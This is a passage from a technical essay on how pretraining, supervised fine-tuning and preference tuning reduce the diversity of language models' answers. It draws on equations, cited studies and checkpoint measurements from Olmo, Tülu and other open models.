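The example assumes that each model sees nothing except its predecessor's text, whereas human pages stay on the web. That makes a large difference. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues from 2024, which found that collapse can be avoided if model-written data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the mathematics for data from a normal distribution, with $n$ new samples in each round. If the new samples replace the old, the variance shrinks to zero. If they accumulate, the expected variance settles at a fraction

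$$\alpha_n = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

of the original, which for 200 samples a round is about 99%.

Selection can undo that protection. Qiao and colleagues prove that if every round keeps only the samples closest to some preferred target, the variance falls to zero even when the old data stay in the pool. The decline follows a power law, fast at first and then slow. Their work is meant for hospitals and banks that check synthetic data against their own limited records, and the proof relies on a simplified model of selection, so it gives no estimate of the effect on web text. But developers of language models also select their data, and if their filters favour text that fits a narrow idea of quality, keeping the human pages may not be enough to preserve variety.

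### From average text to average judgement

Even if the training text represented nobody better than the average writer, the model's judgement could still be better than average, though not if the model simply samples from the mixture of writers. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model's score is the average of its writers' scores, so it can never beat the best of them.

Low temperatures change this by turning the mixture into something like a majority vote. Suppose each writer answers half of all questions correctly, and the writers who get a question wrong give many different answers. The correct answer is then always the most common, and greedy decoding gets every question right. Zhang and colleagues call this denoising, since the individual errors cancel out, as they do in the "wisdom of the crowd".

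Researchers trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated below a chosen limit. They gave the models no ratings and no rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players below 1,000 and below 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500. In the below-1,000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a single blunder could have decided the game.

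A third model, trained on players rated below 1,500, did not surpass those players. Its training games had less variety in the moves that players chose from the same position, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left fewer independent errors to cancel. The experiment is from 2024 and is not evidence of how strong current models are. It is useful because it separates diversity in the training data from diversity in the model's own moves. The model needed varied training data, but it played best when its own moves varied least.

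Abreu and colleagues produced a more extreme case with invented facts. They simulated 100 writers who each got only about 20% of the facts right and made independent errors. A model trained on the writers' text answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the individual writers.

Real writers copy one another, and Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions. If writers are again right half the time but all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right only half the time, and a model that follows it is no more accurate than any one of them. Denoising also can't lead a model to C when most informed writers wrongly prefer A. It gives the user the consensus without individual slips, which may be excellent advice on a settled question and useless on one where the consensus is wrong. Zhang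 and colleagues say that their results offer no evidence of novel reasoning.

Models can improve on the crowd in other ways. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can use the context to give more weight to the writers who are likely to be right, even when everyone else shares an error. Abreu and colleagues simulated writers who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and a model trained on enough of them became highly accurate, provided the writers mostly kept to subjects they knew. A model may also combine facts that no single writer knew together. For example, it might use both a cryptographer's and a lawyer's knowledge to work out whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal.

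### Mathematics as a counterexample

Training on average text does not necessarily give a model average judgement, as the mathematics of 2026 shows. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models. Averaging existing papers could not have produced these solutions, because the papers did not contain them.

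The models also did more than find odd exceptions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released in October, out of about 4,000 problems it had given its model. Only 21% were counterexamples, and the rest were mostly general proofs. Some of the results drew on very obscure material. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of Sauer's own techniques, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The technique and two specialist papers that use it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". The model was therefore able to use material very far from the typical text in its training data.

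This evidence concerns complete systems, including any post-training and search they used, so it can't show how good a base model's judgement is. It also comes from mathematics, where, unlike in most fields, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts will include at least one 99% of the time, and the checker will select it because it is valid, however rare it is.

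Business strategy has no such checker. If a model proposed C in 20% of its answers and C were correct, nothing would distinguish those answers from the rest, and choosing the most common answer would discard them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same limit, since a program can't reward a sound strategy unless it can identify one. Success in mathematics shows that training on ordinary text doesn't limit a model to ordinary answers, but it gives little reason to expect unusual and correct answers where nobody can check them.

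Some questions within mathematics are of this second kind. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) discusses what mathematicians should want to happen once machines can supply the proofs, including which mathematics deserves attention. No proof checker can settle that question. The paper's argument is about who should choose, though, so it isn't evidence that models would choose badly.

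Models can also get strong results while using a narrow range of methods. In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI before the autumn's results, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the few models then good at mathematics differed much less in their approaches than people do and tended to solve the same problems. Human mathematicians who are weaker overall than their colleagues can still prove theorems that those colleagues miss, because they approach the problems differently.

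## Why fine-tuning favours typical answers

Fine-tuning sharpens a model's leaning towards typical answers, even though developers ask raters to choose the better answer, whatever view it takes. This happens partly because of the mathematics of preference tuning and partly because of what raters like.

### The optimum of preference tuning

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and training searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

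$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, in which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rewrites the objective as $\beta \ln Z - \beta D(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$. Training cannot change $\beta \ln Z$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. DPO has the same optimum if people choose between answers in the way the method assumes, as Skobelev and colleagues note, so what follows applies to it too.

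GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the shape of this optimum by comparing two answers at a time:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A gap in reward is added to the logarithm of the ratio, so it multiplies the ratio itself exponentially. Suppose the reference model has learned the informed writers' shares, and A scores just 0.1 more than B and C:

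| Penalty strength β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before fine-tuning, a gap of 0.1 makes one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

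*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be too small to help someone seeking advice. With β at 0.01, a user would need to ask about 55,000 times to expect to see C once.

The formula does not inherently favour typical answers. If C scored 0.1 more than A and B, it would overtake A once β fell below 0.109, so a weak penalty can help a rare view that earns a higher reward. A reward can also correct the reference model. Suppose a model had learned a split of 65%, 30% and 5% from web text. With β at 0.1, rewards of −0.026 for A, 0 for B and 0.139 for C would restore the informed writers' split of 50%, 30% and 20%. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs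 a reward of this kind for a mixture of two normal distributions. However, a developer must already know the right shares to build such a reward.

### When the rewards are equal

In RLVR, correct answers usually get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. Equal rewards cancel out of the ratio, so correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method 15% of the time and by an unusual one 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Once training has removed the failures, the model uses the standard method 94% of the time and the unusual one 6% of the time, so the standard method is still 15 times as common.

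GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer is likely. That is the wrong standard for the question with three positions, because a model that gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% both before and after fine-tuning still matches informed writers. When answers earn equal rewards, fine-tuning preserves the reference model's imbalance between them, which is harmful only if that imbalance was wrong.

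That result describes the end point of ideal training with a KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the path that training takes when it maximises average reward alone. In a simplified model of training, they show that

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Because the probability multiplies the advantage, common answers get larger updates. If A and B both earn 1 and C earns 0, the average reward starts at 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. A's term is then 0.10 and B's is 0.06, and A pulls away from B although they earn the same reward. In an experiment on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard reinforcement learning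 algorithm put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call such collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. If A, B and C all earned 1, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change. When only C is wrong, the advantages of A and B shrink as C disappears, so A's lead grows more and more slowly. With a KL penalty added to the objective, A and B would return to their original ratio at the optimum. But a real training run may stop long before reaching it, so equal rewards don't guarantee that A and B keep that ratio.

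### Does the type of divergence matter?

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, based on the direction in which training measures divergence. SFT minimises the forward divergence, $D(\text{target} \Vert \text{model})$, which is large when the model leaves out answers that the target contains. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, $D(\text{model} \Vert \text{target})$, which is large when the model gives answers that the target lacks. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the reverse form lets a model concentrate on some likely parts of the target and leave out the rest.

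GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation. The contrast between the two divergences comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. If a model is flexible enough to match its target exactly, fully minimising either divergence makes it do so, and a narrow result means the target was narrow. Large language models are very flexible, which supports this view, although no real training run reaches its target exactly.

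The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the reverse form as an advantage because it lets reinforcement learning change one kind of answer without disturbing the others, so the model forgets less of what it learned before. This is compatible with Kruszewski and colleagues' conclusion, since forgetting concerns what a model can still do across different tasks, while output diversity concerns repeated answers to one question. For example, a model that answers A every time may still be able to make the full case for B and C.

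### Typicality bias

The optimum amplifies whatever the reward favours, so it matters what raters favour. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text. They start from people's tendencies to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters with these habits would give a familiar answer a higher score than an equally good unfamiliar one.

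The paper models this by splitting the reward into the answer's real quality and a bonus for typicality:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The probability that a base model gives an answer serves as the measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum turns the bonus into an extra power of the reference probability:

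$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but training builds it into the model's probabilities, so a user who samples at temperature 1 still gets the sharpened distribution.

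To test whether α is positive, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other (standard error 0.07 for both). For each standard deviation by which one answer was more typical than the other, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42 to 47%. α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49, when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness.

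With α at 0.57, and assuming again that a single token determines the position, the informed writers' shares change as follows:

| Penalty strength β | Power | A | B | C | Effective number (collision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.63 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 59.3% | 26.6% | 14.1% | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 67.8% | 22.7% | 9.5% | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.07 |

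With β at 0.1, the model has almost stopped giving C, even though raters considered all three positions equally good. The bias towards typical answers can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Without it, C would overtake A if its true reward were more than 0.09 higher, which corresponds to 52% of raters preferring C on quality alone. With the bias, C needs a lead of 0.61, which corresponds to 65%.

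These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a single token, but for answers of 200 tokens each, the fitted α has to be divided by 200 before it goes into the formula. With β at 0.1, this lowers the power from 6.7 to 1.03, and a power of 1.03 would barely change the shares. With β at 0.001, the power would be 3.85, which is enough for strong sharpening. The test is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

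The power also applies to individual answers, and a popular position may be spread over many of them. Suppose A's supporters use 50 different wordings and B's supporters 30, each with a probability of 1%, while C's supporters use two stock phrases with a probability of 10% each. A power of only 2 would then raise C's share from 20% to 71%. Typicality bias favours typical text, which usually, but not always, expresses a common view.

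Answers matched for correctness can still differ in quality. A clear answer is more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and clear text may be more probable under a base model, so part of α could reflect real differences in quality. The evidence from other datasets is even weaker. In four of them, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but this comparison did not control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 supplied the judgements. The HelpSteer result is still the most direct evidence that the direction in premise 2 comes from raters.

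### Pooling raters who disagree

Raters often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from early RLHF projects with trained labellers. A standard reward model receives no information about who made each comparison, so it must compress everybody's judgements into one score per answer.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if raters compare randomly chosen pairs and there is enough data, the resulting compromise is a reward that ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

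To apply this to A, B and C, we need to know the raters' second choices. Suppose 50% of raters have the preference order A > B > C, 30% have B > C > A, and 20% have C > B > A. A gets 50% against both B and C. B gets 50% against A and 80% against C, for an average of 65%. C gets 50% against A and 20% against B, for an average of 35%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although half the raters put A first. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.42 for B and −0.42 for C. If the reference model gives A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and β is 0.1, the optimal model gives B 97.5% of the time, A 2.5% and C less than 0.02%.

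Pooling therefore favours answers that most raters find tolerable, which need not reflect the most common opinion. This may be why assistants' answers so often read like compromises. Advice chosen this way can be worse than the majority opinion, because an answer that few people object to may not be one that many informed people believe.

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a rater preferred one answer to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, including it produces an average gain of 1.2 units. The pooled reward is still lower for an answer that includes it, because four out of five raters prefer an answer without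 it. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons of this kind alone.

Pooling does less harm when raters disagree only because of random error. If their errors follow the same distribution for every answer, the learned reward correctly ranks the answers by their average benefit. The result from Siththaranjan and colleagues is therefore much more worrying for questions on which groups of people differ systematically than for questions on which individual raters sometimes make mistakes. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could give extremists more influence.

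Xiao and colleagues show that a minority can lose out even when the reward model represents everyone perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, maximising reward without a penalty produces the first answer every time. Adding a KL penalty softens this but brings in the reference model's own bias. Suppose both the reference model and the raters favour A, B and C in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%. A perfect reward is then the logarithm of each share, and the optimum is

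$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

The majority opinion affects the result twice, through the reference model and through the reward. Even with β at 1, A rises to 65.8%, and with β at 0.1 it reaches 99.6%. This effect has the same form as typicality bias with α equal to 1, but it only requires raters and writers to hold similar opinions, even if no rater prefers familiar wording.

Xiao and colleagues want a model's answers to match the distribution of raters' preferences, a goal that suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 49% of raters prefer an answer because they missed an error in it, a good adviser shouldn't give that answer 49% of the time. Preference tuning cannot distinguish a minority view from a mistake, because the preference data record both in the same way.

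### Imitating too few sources

SFT involves no reward, so these arguments don't apply to it directly. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that SFT minimises the forward divergence. The model therefore copies the spread of its examples, whether wide or narrow.

The examples may come from only a few people. If three people write all of them and each sticks to one position, there is a 51% chance that none of the three holds C. Adding writers lowers that chance, but only if they write independently. Forty people who follow the same guidelines on how an assistant should answer may produce little more variety than one person would.

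Selecting which answers to train on can narrow the examples further. Suppose a developer samples four answers at a time from a model that has learned the 50%, 30% and 20% split, and a rater with conventional taste keeps an A if there is one, otherwise a B, and a C only if all four are C. A then makes up 93.8% of the chosen examples, B 6.1% and C 0.2%. SFT on those examples teaches nearly the same distribution as preference tuning with a power of 6.7, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues also treat imitating filtered, high-reward answers as an approximation to training towards a reward-weighted target. Similar selection may explain the sameness that janus saw in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained partly on highly rated outputs.

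### The case that SFT has no built-in direction

Skobelev and colleagues argue that imitation does not inherently narrow a model. Imagine that a developer fine-tunes the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of answers from the reference population. Let $p$ be the population's distribution, $\kappa$ its collision probability, and $b$ the bias, meaning the difference between the average fine-tuned model and $p$. The expected collision ratio is then

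$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{\kappa}\left[\,\text{variance} + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\, p \cdot b\,\right]$$

The variance measures how much the fine-tuned models differ from one another. It can't be negative, and neither can the squared bias, so both push towards mode collapse. The last term, which they call alignment, is positive when the bias adds probability to answers that are already common and negative when it takes probability away from them. Three versions of the running example, where $\kappa$ is 0.38, show how the terms combine:

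| Result of fine-tuning | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the models learn 60/20/20 and half learn 40/40/20 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Every model stops halfway between an even split and the target | 0 | 0.012 | −0.047 | 0.91 |
| Every model stops halfway between 98/1/1 and the target | 0 | 0.088 | 0.115 | 1.53 |

In the first case, the models are right on average, but each is still slightly too repetitive. In the second, they have not yet learned which answers are common, so their answers vary too much. In the third, some of an earlier collapse remains. Whether SFT leaves a model too narrow or too varied depends on where the model started and how much it has learned.

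To test the formula, the researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. Models that started from random weights were too varied with the least data but too repetitive at most sample sizes. SFT can therefore make output either more or less varied, but in this experiment limited data made it less varied more often than not.

They also fine-tuned their four open models on people's answers to the three opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio away from 1. For one Qwen model on a survey of American adults, it began at 0.99, rose to 2.22 with a small sample, and returned to 0.99 with the full training set. On programming problems, fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level,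 some from above and others from below.

This is good evidence that SFT can teach the right amount of variety if there are enough examples from the right people. If a developer instead collects polished answers from a small team of writers, more data from that team would bring the model closer to the team's range of views, which may be much narrower than that of informed writers in general.

The argument does not protect preference tuning, because its target is $\pi^*$ rather than the population's distribution. Skobelev and colleagues separate the two sources of error, writing $\hat\pi$ for the trained model:

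$$\mathbb{E}[\kappa(\hat\pi)] - \kappa(p) = \big(\mathbb{E}[\kappa(\hat\pi)] - \kappa(\pi^*)\big) + \big(\kappa(\pi^*) - \kappa(p)\big)$$

More data and better training can shrink the first bracket to zero. The second depends on the reward, the reference model and β, so it remains however many comparisons raters supply. In the typicality example with a power of 6.7, the collision probability is 0.93 at the optimum and 0.38 among informed writers, a gap of 0.55. A reward that favoured rare answers could make this gap negative, so Skobelev and colleagues do not claim that it is always in the direction of mode collapse.

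## Which stage of training removes the variety

The open models that researchers have examined usually lose more variety during SFT than during preference tuning, even though preference tuning has a built-in tendency to sharpen a model's answers and SFT does not. The evidence comes from checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Few developers publish these, so most studies use Olmo or Tülu 3, both model families from the Allen Institute for AI.

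### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion weights. One is the base model. Three belong to the Think line, whose models write out their reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, whose models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The remaining six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

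Each checkpoint answered prompts from 15 tasks, 16 times per prompt. The researchers measured semantic diversity as the mean embedding distance between the final answers, ignoring any written-out reasoning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RLVR | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
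| Average of all 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Contested values | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Requests from real users | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| General instructions | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 |
| Common misconceptions | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 |
| News summaries | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| School mathematics | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

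On average, the final Think model keeps 38% of the base model's diversity and the final Instruct model keeps 34%, while the RL-Zero models keep 93%.

In the Instruct line, most of DPO's average effect comes from tasks such as summarising news and answering questions about misconceptions. On the four open-ended tasks (contested values, users' requests, stories and general instructions), which are closest to a request for advice, SFT removed about 56% of the diversity on average and DPO about 9%.

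Karouzos and colleagues link the steep loss of variety in the Think line to the source of its SFT examples. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answers in about 2.3 million examples, and SFT copies the spread of positions in its examples. Suppose each of these teachers always takes one position on our question, with a 50% chance that it is A, 30% that it is B and 20% that it is C. There is then a 64% chance that no example supports C, and a 38% chance that all the examples support a single position. Teachers with similar training would agree more often. The Instruct line's 2.2 million examples came from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

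The two lines are hard to compare directly because the Instruct line did not start from the base model. Its SFT started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and recovered about 24 percentage points. Broader data therefore partly reversed a collapse, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would have prevented one. On contested values the broader data recovered very little. The mean distance was 0.41 in the base model, 0.10 after the Think line's SFT and 0.14 after the Instruct line's. Only the Think examples contained reasoning, so the number of sources was not the only difference between the two sets. Isolating the effect of the teachers would require training one copy of the base model with two teachers and another with ten, on the same prompts.

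DPO had a small effect in the Think line, but SFT had left little variety to remove, so this result does not show that DPO preserves variety. Both lines finished with nearly the same amount of variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of data determines when variety disappears and how abruptly, but not how much is left at the end.

RL-Zero's 93% should be read with similar caution, because these models changed less in other ways too, and part of what they preserved was the base model's unpolished behaviour. They solved 50 to 61% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. On contested values, a judging model preferred their answers to the base model's only 52 to 63% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the Instruct and Think lines.

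### Removing wrong answers or narrowing right ones

Some of the lost variety was mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance among correct answers alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance between the Instruct line's answers fell from 0.411 to 0.093. Among correct answers, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for about a tenth of the loss, and the rest came from removing wrong programs.

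They attribute a larger share to narrowing on other tasks: 38% on MBPP (a second set of programming problems), 57 to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on following precise instructions. The MBPP figure is doubtful because the average distances they report for that task imply more than 60%. The method is also inherently limited because a weak base model mostly solves the easier problems, so its correct answers come from a different mix of problems than a fine-tuned model's.

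Even so, removing errors can justify losing a good deal of variety. On school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its mistakes varied. The same vote raised the final Think model's accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model's 16 answers were almost identical, but a single one was still more likely to be correct than the base model's majority answer.

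### Contested values

The prompts in PRISM, the collection of conversations about values and contested topics in the table above, resemble the question with three positions and have no answer key, so this comparison isn't possible for them. Both lines end with 22% of the base model's semantic diversity, and the effective number of answers, measured by the Vendi score, falls from 4.6 to 1.6.

These figures don't show how many viewpoints disappeared. The judging model's strong preference for the fine-tuned answers suggests that some of the base model's variety was rambling or irrelevant text. But answers that disagree can still have a low embedding distance.

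The inference classifier should be better at detecting disagreement. On PRISM, it scores the base model 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95, where a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. Karouzos and colleagues take the Instruct score as a sign that the model's stances had converged along with its phrasing, but they do not know how to interpret the Think score. Sixteen answers split between positions A, B and C would contradict one another, but so would sixteen answers that all defend A with incompatible facts. The classifier scores pairs of sentences without identifying each answer's position, so people would have to read the answers and label their positions to tell a range of opinions from incoherence. The differences between the three scores are also small, which makes them weak evidence.

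PRISM therefore supports premise 2, since fine-tuning clearly made the answers more alike, but it leaves premise 3 open.

### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh repeated the census on open checkpoints, asking each of the 96 questions 20 times. The share of answers that matched the favourite of the 105 models in the main census was as follows:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
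|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT produced the largest change in all three, and in Tülu 3 the later stages slightly reversed it. Output diversity followed the same pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average entropy of the answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 after SFT and 1.15 after DPO. These values correspond to about nine equally common answers, then two and a half, then just over two.

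Part of the jump at SFT comes from the model learning to answer at all. When Parikh compared only the probabilities of the leading answers in each category, SFT raised the favourite's share from 44% to 58%, a much smaller rise than the jump from 23% to 54%. The comparison excludes rarer answers, so it doesn't measure any variety that SFT removed among them.

A later stage of training can work against an earlier one. The larger Olmo model never produced the word "serendipity" before fine-tuning, but the word made up 14% of its answers to "Pick a word" after SFT, 7% after DPO and 2% after RLVR. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contained the word, but some of those imitated a tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. Parikh treats the connection between these examples and the model's answers as a correlation, since nobody has retrained the model without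 the examples.

### The case against preference tuning

Earlier research attributed more of the loss of variety to preference tuning. This argument began with a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which Skobelev and colleagues describe. The study found that RLHF made models' summaries less varied, both for the same text and across different texts, but it found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

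Liu (2026) argues in *The Alignment Tax* that DPO, not SFT, removes the variety. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from every checkpoint of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. A program then grouped answers that shared enough two-word sequences. All ten answers fell into a single group on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO.

With 200 questions, those percentages correspond to zero, three and eight questions. The average number of groups per question uses far more of the data, and it fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and then to 8.01 at DPO. When Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT but had risen to 9.31 by the end of training. Liu's results support the paper's milder conclusion, that the loss of variety depends on the training recipe.

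The measured variety also depends on how answers are grouped. For another model, Qwen3-14B, Liu found that all ten answers fell into one group on 40% of questions when the program compared word sequences, and on 79% when it compared embeddings.

Other studies of checkpoints also do not single out one stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens to which a model gives substantial probability, as Olmo 2 models write stories. SFT cut the branching factor more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3% against 20.5%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter model (14.9% against 25.6%). *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures how well a model can predict each answer from the previous ones. By that measure, the smaller Olmo 2 model lost diversity at SFT, at DPO and again at RLVR.

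The amount of SFT also matters. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gave versions of a coding model with 3 billion weights different amounts of SFT, then trained each with RLVR. Before RLVR, versions with more SFT solved more problems on the first attempt. After RLVR, however, the best chance of finding a correct program within ten attempts was 81% for the version with the least SFT and 48% for the one with the most. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety, because RLVR trains a model by comparing its attempts, and attempts that all get the same reward give it nothing to learn from. *TMS* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in mathematics, where SFT on a single model solution per problem raised first-attempt accuracy but sharply reduced the variety of answers.

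In most of these models, SFT therefore removes more variety than any other stage. Preference tuning narrows the answers further when some variety remains after SFT.

### Whether SFT creates the preference or brings it out

A base model already ranks many of the typical answers first, so SFT may only expose a preference learned in pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) defend this view in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They first gave 100 open-ended prompts to fine-tuned checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 with up to 70 billion weights. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.7 for most prompts, and DPO and RLVR raised it only slightly. This alone is weak evidence of collapse, because quite different answers to the same prompt can score about as high, and this part of the study had no base model for comparison.

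In their second, more informative experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion weights on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format but mentioned none of the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The fine-tuned model still favoured one comparison for every topic except hope.

The researchers then added one metaphor about each test topic. When the metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the model's answers. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, that comparison made up 1% to 12% of the answers. When it used food, the model did not adopt the comparison. For example, after a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still mostly called time a river.

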